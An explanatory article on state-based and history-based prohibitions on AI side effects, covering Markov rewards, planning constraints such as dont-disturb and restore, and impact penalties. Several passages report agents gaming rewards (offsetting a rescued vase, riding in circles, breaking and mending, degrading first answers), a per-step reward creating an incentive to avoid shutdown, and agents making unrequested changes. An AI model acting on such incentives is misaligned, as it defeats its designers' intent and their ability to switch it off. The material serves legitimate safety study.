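# State-based and history-based prohibitions on side effects

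## States, histories and rewards: the terms and an example

In artificial intelligence, a side effect is a change that an agent makes to the world while doing its task but that the task does not require. An agent is a robot or program that chooses a series of actions in pursuit of a goal. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives two typical cases. A robot that carries a box across a room should not break vases on the way, and a program that removes a computer virus should not delete files unnecessarily. The paper also describes an agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette. A broken egg can no more be put back together than a broken vase, but the task requires breaking it. So a prohibition on side effects cannot forbid all change, or even all irreversible change.

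Designers can word such prohibitions in many ways, and some wordings require more information than others to check whether the agent has complied. An observer can tell whether the vase is intact by looking once at the shelf, but not whether the robot has been in the room before or whether the vase would have fallen anyway. This difference matters for reinforcement learning, the family of methods in which an agent learns from numerical rewards, because in the standard setting the reward at each step depends only on that step.

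### The model

The standard model of an agent is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, transition probabilities, a reward function and a discount factor. A state is all the information in the model about the world at one moment. At each time step, the agent takes an action a in the current state s, and the world moves to a next state s′ with probability p(s′ | s, a). The agent then receives a reward, which is a single number.

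A policy is the agent's rule of conduct: for every state, it gives the probability of each action. A history (or trajectory) is the sequence of states and actions up to a given moment, or over a whole run. The return adds up the rewards, with later ones shrunk by the discount γ, a number between 0 and 1:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The agent's goal is to find a policy with the highest expected return. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a return of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

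"Markov" means that the probabilities for the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes this as "a restriction not on the decision process, but on the state". If something in the past affects the future, the designer has to include it in the state, and the chapter explicitly allows states that contain memories of earlier sensations. Most of what follows depends on this point, because designers usually choose the state with the task in mind, and a prohibition may depend on facts that the task does not.

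### A corridor, a room and a vase

The example world has two places, a corridor H and a room M. M contains a vase, which is intact or broken. A state consists of the agent's place and the vase's condition, so there are four states: (H, intact), (H, broken), (M, intact) and (M, broken). The agent starts in (H, intact). Its actions are to wait, walk to the other place, or rush there. Walking is harmless, but rushing into M breaks an intact vase with probability 0.2. Unless stated otherwise, nobody can mend a broken vase and nothing but the agent moves.

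Suppose the designer wants to discourage breakage by means of the reward. There are three places to attach the penalty.

A reward on states, R(s), might subtract 0.5 for every step the vase is broken. At γ = 0.9, these penalties have a discounted total of 5 from the moment the vase breaks. A reward on transitions, R(s, a, s′), might subtract 5 once, on the step when the vase goes from intact to broken. A reward on state-action pairs, R(s, a), might subtract 1 for rushing out of (H, intact), whether or not the vase breaks. The expected penalty for a rush is the same in all three cases, since a rush breaks the vase with probability 0.2 and 0.2 × 5 = 1. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the general formula for the standard model, in which R(s, a) is the average of R(s, a, s′) over the possible next states.

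The three forms are not fully equivalent. If someone glues the vase back together, the penalty on states stops, but the penalty already given for the transition remains. If a cat breaks something, the agent is penalized under the state and transition forms but not under the penalty on rushing. More importantly, all three are Markov rewards, because each depends only on the present step. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) likewise allows reward functions to depend on a state, a state and action, or a state, action and next state, but not on history. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) uses only the simplest form, R(s), because the state can always be extended to include the last action. Turning a reward on transitions into a reward on states requires adding the previous state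 as well.

A non-Markov reward takes the whole history as its input. *Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) defines the reward function in its decision process on sequences of states and actions of any length, so Markov rewards are a special case. The number of cases such a reward has to cover grows quickly with the length of the history. The corridor world has only four states, but over twenty steps the agent can choose among 3²⁰ sequences of actions, about 3.5 billion. Abel and colleagues give this growth as one of their reasons for studying Markov rewards.

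### Five bans

Now consider five things that an owner of the vase might say to the robot.

"The vase is intact" is the easiest to check, because it depends only on the second half of the present state. A ban of this kind is state-based, which means the agent is in breach exactly when it is in one of a fixed set of bad states, here (H, broken) and (M, broken). *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz et al., 2022) studies such bans in automated planning, the field that computes whole sequences of actions in advance. It calls the condition that picks out the bad states an avoid condition, a formula without any reference to time that must be false throughout the plan. Such a ban can still be hard to obey, because a planner may reach a state that is not yet bad but from which every continuation leads to a bad one. Steinmetz et al. developed ways of recognising these states early.

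Suppose there is a door between H and M, and the state records whether it is open or shut. The robot's rule is "leave the door as you found it". An open door at the end of a run doesn't show whether the robot obeyed, because the final state doesn't record the door's starting position. The robot obeyed if it found the door open and failed if it found it shut. When every run starts with the door shut, the designer can replace the rule with "the door is shut at the end", which needs only the final state. When the starting position varies, somebody has to keep a copy of it.

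Whether a robot has obeyed "never enter the room twice" depends on its path. Compare a robot that has walked from H into M with one that has walked from H into M, back to H and into M again. Both are now in (M, intact), but only the second has disobeyed. A ban is history-based when, as here, two histories can end in the same state and one can violate the ban while the other does not. Penalizing the transition from H to M does not help, because the first and second entries are the same transition from the same state. A later section proves that no Markov reward on these states expresses the ban. The policy has the same limitation, since it assigns the same probabilities to actions in (H, intact) however many times the robot has been there.

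"Do not cause irreversible change" is a reachability condition, meaning that it concerns which states the agent can still reach. In the basic world, no sequence of actions leads from (M, broken) back to (M, intact). If a pot of glue is added, such a sequence exists, although the broken vase looks the same. So neither the present state nor the full history is enough to tell whether the condition is met; one also needs the transition probabilities, which determine what the agent can still reach. The robot can violate the condition without damaging anything, for example by letting the door lock behind it when it has no key. Checking the condition does not always require memory. If the transition probabilities are known and fixed, and the start is fixed too, a designer can work out in advance which states have no way back and treat those as the bad states.

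The rule "Do not be the one who breaks it" depends on what would have happened without the robot. The history often settles this, because it records who did what, but not always. Suppose the robot knocks the vase over at step 3, and the cat would have done so at step 4. The history shows that the robot broke the vase. But comparing step 5 with the same step in a world where the robot did nothing shows no difference, because the vase is broken in both. That second world never took place, so it is not part of any history and can only be computed from a model of how the world behaves.

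The door ban and the cat ban both measure side effects by comparing the present state with another state, called the baseline. The door ban's baseline is the starting state, and the cat ban's is the state that would have resulted if the agent had done nothing. The section on irreversible change explains how the choice of baseline affects the agent's behaviour.

### The sorting depends on the state

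Which of these labels fits a ban depends on what the state records. If the robot's state includes an entry counter with the values 0, 1 and "2 or more", the four states become at most twelve. The robot on its first visit and the robot on its second are then in different states, and "never enter the room twice" becomes a state-based ban whose bad states are those with the counter at "2 or more". Similarly, if the state includes the door's original position, the present state is enough to check the ban concerning the door. Conversely, if the state leaves out the vase and records only H and M, even "the vase is intact" is no longer state-based, because a rush into M that breaks the vase and a rush that spares it end in the same state.

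In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), an agent on a grid has to visit the coffee machine and then the office. It earns 1 for reaching the office after visiting the coffee machine and 0 otherwise, so its position alone cannot determine the reward. Abel and colleagues show that no Markov reward captures the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid where the state is a pair of coordinates. If the state also recorded the last move, a penalty on every change of direction would capture the task.

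*Planning and Learning for Non-markovian Negative Side Effects Using Finite State Controllers* (Srivastava, Saisubramanian and colleagues) gives an example closer to real side effects. A self-driving car splashes pedestrians when it takes puddles at speed, which its owner tolerates occasionally but not all the time. The car's state holds everything it needs for navigation, but that doesn't include the number of puddles so far. The side effect is therefore non-Markovian for a state that is Markovian for the driving task. An earlier paper, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022), had already defined these terms. It attaches the probability of a side effect to a whole trajectory, and calls the side effect Markovian when it shows immediately after a single action in a state. Its main example, a box that dirties a rug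 as the robot pushes it across, is Markovian, unlike the puddle example.

Murphy notes that the Markov assumption loses no generality, because the state can in principle be expanded to include the entire past. Yet the same book also says that rewards will in general need to be non-Markovian. In its example from the video game Minecraft, it can be hard to tell from a single state whether an agent has sheared a sheep to obtain wool. The two remarks are compatible because the second is about the states that designers actually work with, rather than all the states they could define.

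Each yes-or-no fact added to the state doubles the number of states, so twenty of them multiply it by about a million. Srivastava and colleagues warn that an expanded state can make the original planning task intractable. In one version of their puddle example, the side effect occurs when the car drives fast through puddles for more than 25 per cent of its trip, and a counter for that has to grow with the length of the trip. If the state becomes the whole history, every prohibition is state-based, but no state recurs within a run, and an agent that keeps a separate estimate for each state has almost nothing to learn from. Researchers are therefore interested in adding only as much memory as the reward requires, which is how *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the automata discussed in a later section.

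A more awkward difficulty is that the designer has to know which ban is coming to add the right counter. The entry counter is easy to add for a designer who has already thought of the room, but both Srivastava and colleagues and Saisubramanian and colleagues stress that people often discover side effects only after deployment, because the relevant facts had nothing to do with the task.

### Never, at the end, and at what price

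"Don't break the vase" can mean that the vase must never be broken, or that it must be intact when the robot has finished. In the basic world these requirements are equivalent, because a broken vase stays broken. If glue is available, a robot that breaks the vase at step 3 and mends it at step 8 violates the first requirement but satisfies the second.

*Preferences and Soft Constraints in PDDL3* (Gerevini and Long, 2006) extends PDDL, the standard language for describing planning problems, with the operators "always", for conditions that hold in every state of the plan, and "at end", for conditions on the last state. It also has "at-most-once", which fits the room ban exactly. The condition may become true, stay true for several steps and become false again, but it may not become true a second time, so a robot that spends five steps in M has made one visit.

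"Never broken" is state-based even if a broken vase can be glued back together. An intact vase may have been in pieces an hour ago, but the rule only requires checking at each step whether the vase is broken now and applying a penalty if it is. The return includes that penalty even after a repair, so the state doesn't need to record the breakage. "Intact at the end" depends only on the last state, provided that the model marks it as the last. If a run stops after a hundred steps, the state has to include a clock.

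The other distinction is between a hard ban and a finite penalty. Gerevini and Long call a constraint strong if every valid plan must satisfy it. A soft constraint has a weight, and the planner looks for the plan whose violated constraints have the lowest total weight. In their example, three soft constraints weigh 10, 5 and 1. A plan that violates the first and third scores 11 and a plan that violates the second and third scores 6, so the second plan is better.

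In the corridor, suppose that rushing earns the robot 3 more than walking. With a penalty of 5 for a breakage, the expected loss is only 1, so the robot with the highest expected return rushes. Walking has the higher expected return only if the penalty exceeds 15. Discounting weakens the penalty further. At γ = 0.9, a penalty of 5 for a breakage twenty steps away counts for about 0.6 today. A hard ban rules out every policy with any chance of breaking the vase, whatever the gain, and if all routes carry some risk, it leaves the robot with no permitted route. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty for this reason. A strict rule against making the starting state unreachable would forbid making the omelette however large the reward, whereas a well-chosen penalty would be larger than the gain from walking through a vase to save a few steps but smaller than the reward for the omelette. Srivastava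 and colleagues take a middle course and limit the expected frequency of each kind of side effect. A limit of zero is equivalent to a hard ban.

The severity of a ban does not affect what information it needs. If the state has no counter, the fine for entering M applies to the robot's first visit as well as its second, however high the owner sets it.

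## Definitions from planning that compare the present with the start

Planning researchers gave rules such as "leave the door as you found it" an exact form in the 1990s. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) uses classical planning, where a goal is a condition on the last state and any sequence of actions that reaches such a state counts as a plan. A robot whose goal is to fill a pothole can therefore succeed while leaving the steamroller and an oil slick on a busy highway. A software agent whose goal is to bring disk use below 90 per cent can succeed by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup.

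Classical planning also assumes that the agent knows the starting state completely, that every action has a predictable result and that nothing but the agent changes the world. Under these assumptions, Weld and Etzioni defined two constraints that a user can add to any goal.

### Dont-disturb and restore

Let G be the goal, W₀ the starting state, Wⱼ the state after the j-th action and Wₙ the last state. C is a condition, such as "file f is compressed", that may contain variables. A substitution θ replaces the variables with particular objects, so Cθ might be "thesis.tex is compressed". W ⊨ Cθ means that Cθ is true in W.

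dont-disturb(C): for every j from 1 to n and every θ, if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

restore(C): for every θ, if W₀ ⊨ Cθ then Wₙ ⊨ Cθ or G ⊨ ¬Cθ

dont-disturb(C) means that any instance of C that held at the start must still hold after every action. Under restore(C), it only has to hold at the end, unless the goal requires the opposite. Neither constraint requires the agent to make true any instance of C that was false at the start. If C is "Gore's file f is protected from reading", the agent must not expose a protected file, but it can ignore one that was already readable.

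For the disk-space agent, the user might write

dont-disturb(written.to.tape(f) ∨ isa(f, file))

so that every file that exists at the start must, after each action, either still exist or have a copy on tape. Weld and Etzioni's planner builds its plan by adding actions that serve some unmet subgoal. Before it adds one, it compares each effect of the action with each constraint. Suppose it considers the command that deletes paper.tex. The effect is that paper.tex no longer exists, which violates the constraint if there is no tape copy. The planner then has four possible repairs.

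The agent can disavow the threat if the effect was already true at the start. For example, it can delete a scratch file that it created during the run, because that file did not exist at the start. If the effect occurs only under some condition, the agent can confront the threat by making that condition false. If emptying the trash destroys paper.tex only when paper.tex is in the trash, the agent can take the file out first. It can evade the threat by making another part of the constraint true, here by copying the file to tape. Otherwise it has to refuse the action and look for another way to free space.

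With paper.tex, the planner cannot disavow, because the file existed at the start, and it cannot confront, because the delete command works unconditionally. It has to back the file up or leave it alone. If neither leads to a plan, the agent declines the order.

### Which constraint yields to the goal

Weld and Etzioni took this ranking from Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, in which not harming people comes before obeying them. They meant dont-disturb for conditions so hazardous that the agent should never cause them, whatever its orders, and restore for tidiness, such as hanging up phones, closing drawers and recompressing files. They want the agent to carry out an order even if the only way to do so leaves one file uncompressed.

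The formula for restore makes an exception only when the goal itself entails the opposite of Cθ, as when the user orders the agent to uncompress the file. If the user only wants the file printed, and the agent cannot compress it again, the plan violates restore. The planner nevertheless behaves as intended because it first finds a plan for the goal without considering tidiness, then adds a cleanup goal for each protected fact that the plan disturbed, and drops any cleanup goal that it cannot achieve.

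This procedure can miss a tidy plan. If two actions both achieve the goal and the planner chooses the one whose mess can't be cleaned up, it does not go back and try the other. Doing so could require searching every plan that achieves the goal. Weld and Etzioni did not encounter this problem in the cases they investigated, and they note that most actions in software and in kitchens have an inverse.

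Constraints on behaviour can contradict each other, as when one requires a door to be open throughout and another requires it to be shut. No algorithm can always tell whether a set of ordinary constraints is consistent. But dont-disturb constraints never contradict each other, because they only protect facts that were true in the starting state, so an agent that does nothing satisfies them all. The same argument applies to restore constraints. "Leave the door as you found it" is a pair of restore constraints, one for "open" and one for "shut", and only one applies in any given run.

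Weld and Etzioni also allow dont-disturb(P(x) ∧ ¬P(x)), which they read as a ban on changing P for any object. This reading depends on treating the two halves as separate constraints. As a single formula, P(x) ∧ ¬P(x) is false of every object at the start, so the definition would protect nothing.

### What a copy of the start can settle

An agent can check dont-disturb at each step by comparing the present state with a stored copy of the starting state. To check restore, it must also know which state is the last. Neither check requires a record of the path in between. In the corridor world, four starting states and four present states make at most sixteen pairs, and a single stored bit is enough for the door ban. If every run begins in the same state, the copy never varies and dont-disturb becomes an ordinary state-based ban.

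Avoid conditions need no copy at all: Steinmetz et al. count a plan as compliant only if the formula for the bad states is false from the first state to the last, however the run began. The difference shows in a few runs of the vase robot, assuming that glue is available and the goal does not concern the vase:

| Run | avoid "the vase is broken" | dont-disturb "the vase is intact" | restore "the vase is intact" |
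|---|---|---|---|
| Vase intact at the start; robot breaks it and leaves it | violated | violated | violated |
| Vase intact at the start; robot breaks it, then glues it | violated | violated | satisfied |
| Vase broken at the start; robot leaves it | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| Vase broken at the start; robot glues it, then breaks it again | violated | satisfied | satisfied |
| Vase intact at the start; robot enters the room twice and touches nothing | satisfied | satisfied | satisfied |

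An obvious way to plan around an avoid condition is to add "the formula is false" to the preconditions of every action and to the goal. On 573 solvable tasks where any compliant plan would do, a planner that did this solved only 43, mostly because rewriting the formula for every action made the tasks very large. A planner that discarded bad states as it met them solved 271. Steinmetz et al. also computed "traps", sets of states from which the agent cannot reach the goal without passing through a bad state. Traps helped most on 290 tasks that had no compliant plan. A planner that only discarded bad states proved this for 83 of them, and the best method with traps proved it for 139. These computations require knowing what each action can lead to, but they don't require a record of what the agent has done.

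Both of Weld and Etzioni's constraints protect only what was true at the start, as the fourth run in the table shows. This rarely matters in their static world, but in an office, the constraints would not protect a document the owner writes five minutes after the agent begins.

In the fifth run, comparing the present with the start gives the same result after one visit or ten, so these definitions do not count visits. A dont-disturb constraint on being outside the room would forbid even the first visit.

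Comparing the present state with the start can enforce an order of actions only if the earlier action leaves a lasting fact in the state. The tape constraint makes the agent back up a file before deleting it, which works because the tape copy remains in the state. A rule such as "ask the owner before deleting" cannot be checked this way unless the state also records that the agent asked.

Restore also has a weakness in that a replacement can satisfy it. If C is "there is a vase on the shelf", a robot can smash an heirloom vase and put a cheap one in its place. A condition that names the particular vase would rule this out, provided the model represents each vase as a separate object.

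Some current tests of AI agents check only the final state, without comparing it with the start. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) evaluates agents on office software with programs that check whether the requested record exists at the end, so an agent that also creates a second record passes. The paper therefore adds an audit of the requests that the agents sent. On tasks that only required looking something up, where any change is unrequested, an agent working through a terminal made changes on 9 of 465 tasks and an agent with a set of tools on 2 of 466. The audit checks the history, so it can catch a change that the agent later undid, which a comparison of the first and last states would miss, but it does not establish what the system finally contained.

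### Preserving facts, goals and policies

In Weld and Etzioni's approach, the user has to list every condition worth protecting. *Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) gives definitions that don't depend on such a list. In its models, as in much of classical planning, a state is a set of true facts, and every fact outside the set is false.

Their simplest measure counts changed facts. A plan has a "fluent side effect" ("fluent" is the planners' word for a fact that can change) when a fact is true at the start and false at the end, or the reverse, and the goal did not call for the change. A fluent-preserving plan has as few of these as possible. This amounts to putting a restore constraint on every fact and its negation, then counting violations instead of forbidding them. If the robot breaks a vase and mends it, the measure counts no side effect. A vase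 left broken counts as much as a moved chair unless the designer gives it more weight.

Klassen and colleagues acknowledge that this is close to an idea earlier researchers called "very naive". In a changing world, an agent that minimises the distance to the starting state will also try to stop people and natural processes from changing anything. The problem does not appear in classical planning, because only the agent's actions change the state.

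The other two measures concern the agents who use the same environment afterwards. A plan has a goal side effect on agent i if i could have reached some goal G′ from the starting state, using its own actions, but cannot reach it from the final state. The designer supplies a list H of such pairs of goals and agents, all achievable at the start, and a weight w for each. The score of a plan π is

score(π) = Σ w(G′, i) × [1 if i cannot reach G′ from the final state of π, otherwise 0]

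where the sum runs over H. A goal-preserving plan has the lowest possible score. If each weight is the probability that agent i will be the next to act and will want G′, this plan has the best chance of not obstructing whoever comes next. The weights can also express how important it is to keep an option open, even one that nobody is likely to use.

A policy side effect occurs when another agent's existing way of reaching its goal stops working. The goal may still be reachable, but the agent has to find another route. Any plan that makes the goal unreachable also defeats every policy for reaching it.

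Goal and policy side effects are reachability conditions, related to the reinforcement learning penalties covered in a later section. Many of those penalties protect the agent's own future options, which does not always protect the options of others. If a tall robot puts a tool on a high shelf, it can still reach the tool, but a shorter agent cannot. Once the list H is fixed, checking either measure requires the final state and the transition rules. The starting state matters only for deciding which goals and policies belong in H.

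### Turning side effects into costs

Klassen and colleagues translated each problem into one where some actions have a cost, so that an existing planner could find the plan with the fewest side effects by minimizing total cost.

For changed facts, the translation adds an action called "end", which the agent can take only when it has reached the original goal. After that, only bookkeeping actions are available. Each fact outside the goal has two of them. One has a cost of 0 and is available if the fact has its starting value, and the other has a cost of 1 and is available if the value has changed. The new goal requires one bookkeeping action for every such fact, so if the agent has changed four of them, the bookkeeping has a total cost of 4. The translation uses the copy of the starting state to decide which value of each fact gets the cost of 0, so that copy is now part of the action definitions.

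For policies, the designer supplies a plan that another agent might follow. The translation works backwards from that agent's goal to find the conditions under which the whole plan, or just its last few actions, would succeed. If any of these conditions holds at the end, the bookkeeping action adds no penalty. Otherwise, it adds a penalty equal to the policy's weight. For goals, a "clone" action copies the state when the main agent finishes. The planner then tries to reach each goal on the list in turn using the other agent's actions, resetting the state to the copy between goals. Each goal it fails to reach adds a penalty equal to that goal's weight.

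Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues prove in *Planning to Avoid Side Effects (Technical Appendix)* that these translations are correct. Each plan for the original problem extends to a translated plan whose cost is at most the original plan's side-effect score, and every translated plan has a cost at least as high as the score of the original plan it contains. The lowest cost therefore equals the lowest score.

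### The truck and the beaver

In the paper's example, a robot truck drives across a grid to a factory and leaks oil on every cell it touches. Animals cannot enter an oily cell. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. With weights of 1, driving straight to the factory has a score of 3, because the oil blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three cells on the way. A goal-preserving plan uses these cleanings to let the beaver reach the tree and the raccoon reach the fountain, which lowers the score to 1. This plan still defeats two of the animals' three policies, because the beaver cannot reach the wood and the raccoon has to take a different path from the one it intended.

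The fluent-preserving plan was much worse for the animals. It changed 13 facts instead of 17 but still blocked all three goals, because its measure gives an oily cell in an unused corner the same weight as one in the beaver's path.

Klassen and colleagues also adapted three standard planning domains, in which the agents are aircraft, floor-painting robots and warehouse hoists. Including the truck, this made ten distinct problems. Across all ten, the ordinary plans changed 77 facts beyond the goal, defeated 40 of 52 policies and blocked 6 of 27 goals. The fluent-preserving plans changed 50 facts but still defeated 33 policies and blocked 4 goals. The policy-preserving plans defeated 11 policies, and the goal-preserving plans blocked one goal, the beaver's wood.

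In one floor-painting problem, the fluent-preserving plan changed only 2 facts, compared with 6 for the ordinary plan, but it blocked a goal that the ordinary plan left achievable. Robots in this domain cannot stand on a painted tile, so a very small change can cut a robot off. The number of changed facts is a poor measure of how much a plan obstructs others, at least in these problems. Klassen and colleagues chose domains where agents can easily get in each other's way, and they caution that the numbers depend heavily on the domain.

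Ordinary planning took about half a second per problem, while planning with the goal-preserving translation took between 14 and 97 seconds. Irrelevant objects also slowed the planner. Adding one duplicate of every object in a warehouse problem increased the time for fluent-preserving planning from 7 to 44 seconds, and adding two duplicates increased it to 163.5 seconds.

That slowdown matters because these methods need detailed models. A planner cannot try to preserve a vase that its model leaves out. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) point out in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models* that people have usually built planning models by hand for one purpose, with few facts beyond those the goal requires. Models learned from data may contain many more facts, including some that the person setting the goal does not know about. That person is then more likely to specify an incomplete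 goal, but the planner may also be able to detect side effects that the person did not foresee.

The list H can also be incomplete, and a robot may cause more disruption elsewhere to protect the goals on it. The method considers only the next goal someone pursues and assumes that the other agents wait until the robot has finished.

Some side effects damage no objects. A household robot that rearranges the kitchen cupboards may break nothing but still leave its owner unable to find the cups. In *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, Klassen, Muise and McIlraith handle such cases by including each agent's beliefs in the state. The planner can then prefer plans that leave people with true beliefs, just as it prefers plans that leave the vase intact.

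## What a reward on states can prevent

A reinforcement learning agent often keeps acting after it has finished its task, whereas a planner stops once its plan has reached the goal. If the designer has penalized side effects, the penalty continues to apply during this time. Whether the agent then leaves its finished work alone depends on how the designer rewarded the task.

### The vase on the conveyor belt

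Krakovna and colleagues built a small test world in which a vase rides on a conveyor belt and breaks if it reaches the end. The agent earns a reward for taking the vase off. The side-effect penalty compares the actual world with the inaction baseline, the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The vase breaks in that baseline, so a rescued vase counts as a deviation, and the agent is penalized for it at every step. The agent can end the penalty by putting the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

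A ten-step version shows how strong the incentive is. The agent takes the vase off the belt on the first step and receives a penalty of λ for every step on which the vase differs from the baseline. Suppose there is no discounting and the agent can, on the second step, put the vase back exactly where the belt would have carried it.

| What the agent does | Reward of 1, once, for taking the vase off | Reward of r for every step the vase is off the belt |
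|---|---|---|
| Leaves the vase on the belt | 0 | 0 |
| Takes it off, then puts it back | 1 − λ | r − λ |
| Takes it off and keeps it off | 1 − 10λ | 10(r − λ) |

With the one-off reward, putting the vase back scores 9λ more than keeping it safe, however small λ is. At λ = 0.3, keeping it safe gives −2, putting it back gives 0.7 and doing nothing gives 0. If λ is above 1, the agent never touches the vase. A larger one-off reward doesn't stop the agent from putting the vase back, because the agent gets the same reward for keeping it safe. Krakovna and colleagues gave a reward of 50 in a run of twenty steps, and the agent still put the vase back under five of the eight penalties they tried with this baseline.

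The right-hand column follows *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020), in which Victoria Krakovna suggested rewarding every state in which the task is complete. Each step with the vase off the belt now adds r − λ, so keeping it safe is the best plan exactly when r > λ. If r < λ, the agent lets the vase break. At r = 1 and λ = 0.3, the three plans give 0, 0.7 and 7. Discounting does not change the condition, because it shrinks the reward and the penalty on each step by the same factor. The post uses a reward of 1, which removes the offsetting incentive only if the penalty for a rescued vase is below 1 per step, a condition the post does not state.

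In the post, the designer can reward either a vase off the belt or an intact vase. The two rewards differ while the intact vase is still on the belt. An agent that receives r for an intact vase gains nothing by acting early and loses λ for each step that it does, so its best plan is to wait until just before the vase falls. The condition is again r > λ.

Removing all incentives to offset would be simpler, but some offsetting is desirable. An agent that goes to the shop has to open the front door, and its owner wants it to shut the door behind it. In a version of this example in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020), wind comes through the open door and knocks over a vase. Opening the door is only a means to the task, whereas the whole purpose of taking a vase off the belt is to keep it safe. A penalty that compares states does not reflect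 this distinction. Krakovna leaves it to the task reward, because a designer has to specify what the agent should achieve anyway. The penalty then applies to every deviation, and the task reward outweighs it for the deviations that the designer wants.

In the comments, Rohin Shah posted a newsletter summary by a contributor named Flo, who thought state-based rewards were intuitively the right choice when completing the task does not end the episode. If the episode ends as soon as the vase is off the belt, the agent has no time to put it back, so a one-off reward works.

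### Problems with a continuing reward

Lindner and colleagues object that a reward high enough to prevent offsetting may also be high enough to make new side effects worthwhile. Suppose the only place for the vase is in front of a fire exit, and the blocked exit counts as a second deviation, so the penalty is 2λ per step. The agent will still rescue the vase if r > 2λ. A designer who wants the agent to rescue the vase only when this doesn't block the exit needs r to be between λ and 2λ. With r = 1, λ has to be between 0.5 and 1. Lindner and colleagues note that designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the agent behaves well. If they lower it by a fixed amount each time, they can go straight from an agent that does nothing to one that is unsafe, for example by lowering λ from 1.2 to 0.4. The objection is weaker if there is also a harmless place for the vase, because using it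 reduces the agent's penalty by λ per step.

Some tasks also have no state in which they are complete, such as running a chemical plant for a reward proportional to its output. When a state-based task reward is not feasible, Vika suggests restarting the baseline from the state in which the agent last earned a reward. Once the agent has taken the vase off the belt, the baseline is a world in which the vase is already off, so the agent is not penalized for leaving it there. But this assumes that rewards are rare. In the chemical plant, the baseline would restart at every step, and the agent would have no incentive to undo anything, including the open door. Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal model to work out which effects follow from reaching the goal, and preventing the agent from undoing those effects but no others. This also requires a goal state.

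Their last objection is that a continuing reward gives an agent a reason to avoid being shut down. If someone switches it off after step 4, it loses 6(r − λ), or 4.2 with the numbers above, whereas an agent with a one-off reward loses nothing. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) warns more generally that repeated per-step bonuses can favour longer runs or delayed endings. The incentive in the vase example depends on the reward ending at shutdown. If the designer's model continues to count the steps after shutdown, the agent loses nothing, because the vase stays off the belt without its help.

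Changing the task reward also doesn't remove other incentives that the penalty creates. Stuart Armstrong raised one of these in the comments, and *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* works through an example. A robot on its way to a blue button passes near a red one and receives a penalty because the red button has become easier to reach. If the robot can easily make itself unable to walk towards the red button, it gains by doing so, even though it never intended to press that button.

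### One penalty or a penalty at every step

The designer can similarly penalize damage once, when it happens, or at every step while it lasts. In the corridor world, the single penalty of 5 for breaking the vase and the penalty of 0.5 per step while it is broken are equivalent only if the vase stays broken.

If the robot has glue, only the per-step penalty gives it a reason to mend the vase. Mending it by the next step avoids a penalty of 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5, so the robot will do so if the work loses it less reward than that. But the glue also gives the robot less reason to walk carefully, because if it breaks the vase and repairs it immediately, it loses 0.5 plus the reward lost to the work, instead of 5. If the owner objects to the breakage itself, the single penalty is the better deterrent. A designer can also combine the two penalties.

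The per-step penalty applies no matter who broke the vase. Suppose a guest wants to smash an old vase of their own, and the state records the vase's condition. A robot that does nothing loses 5, and a robot that takes the vase away from the guest loses nothing. Krakovna and colleagues (2020) give a formal test for this kind of interference. They set the task reward to zero and compare the remaining reward under different policies. If some policy earns more than the default policy, such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere. The robot has this incentive because taking the vase away earns more than doing nothing. In another version of the conveyor belt, the belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. It moves in the same way, but now the agent should leave the sushi on the belt.

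A single penalty on any change from intact to broken has the same problem. A penalty on rushing avoids that problem but doesn't cover any of the other ways the robot might break something.

### Rewards for repair and how to close the loop

A designer who wants repairs might reward them directly, for example by giving 5 points each time the vase goes from broken to intact. A robot with glue and an intact vase then earns nothing by leaving the vase alone, but it can earn 5 points every second step, or 25 in ten steps, by repeatedly breaking and mending it.

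A similar loop occurred in a 1998 experiment quoted in Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016). Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a bicycle, rewarding it for driving towards the goal but not penalizing it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained language models to answer a question, argue against their own answer and then settle on a final one. Rewarding a model for correcting a flawed first answer gives it a reason to make that answer worse, an exploit Abbasloo and Cheng had observed in their own codebase. Their reward gives 1 for a correct first answer and 1 for a correct final answer, and the reward for the final answer doubles if the first answer and the objection were both wrong. Apart from a smaller reward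 for judging the objection correctly, a model that is right both times receives 2. A model that starts with a wrong answer, meets a wrong objection and still ends with the right answer also receives 2, so it gains nothing by making its first answer worse. First-answer accuracy did not fall during training.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed that some well-known bugs of this kind come from rewards that lack a particular form. In that form, the designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following to the reward for each step:

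F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Let Φ be 0 when the vase is intact and −5 when it is broken, with γ = 0.9. Breaking the vase adds 0.9 × (−5) − 0 = −4.5. Mending it adds 0 − (−5) = 5, or 4.5 when discounted by one step. Breaking and then mending the vase therefore adds 0 in total.

The same cancellation happens along any path. When the discounted terms are added up, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. As *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (2026) shows, the total after T steps is

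γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

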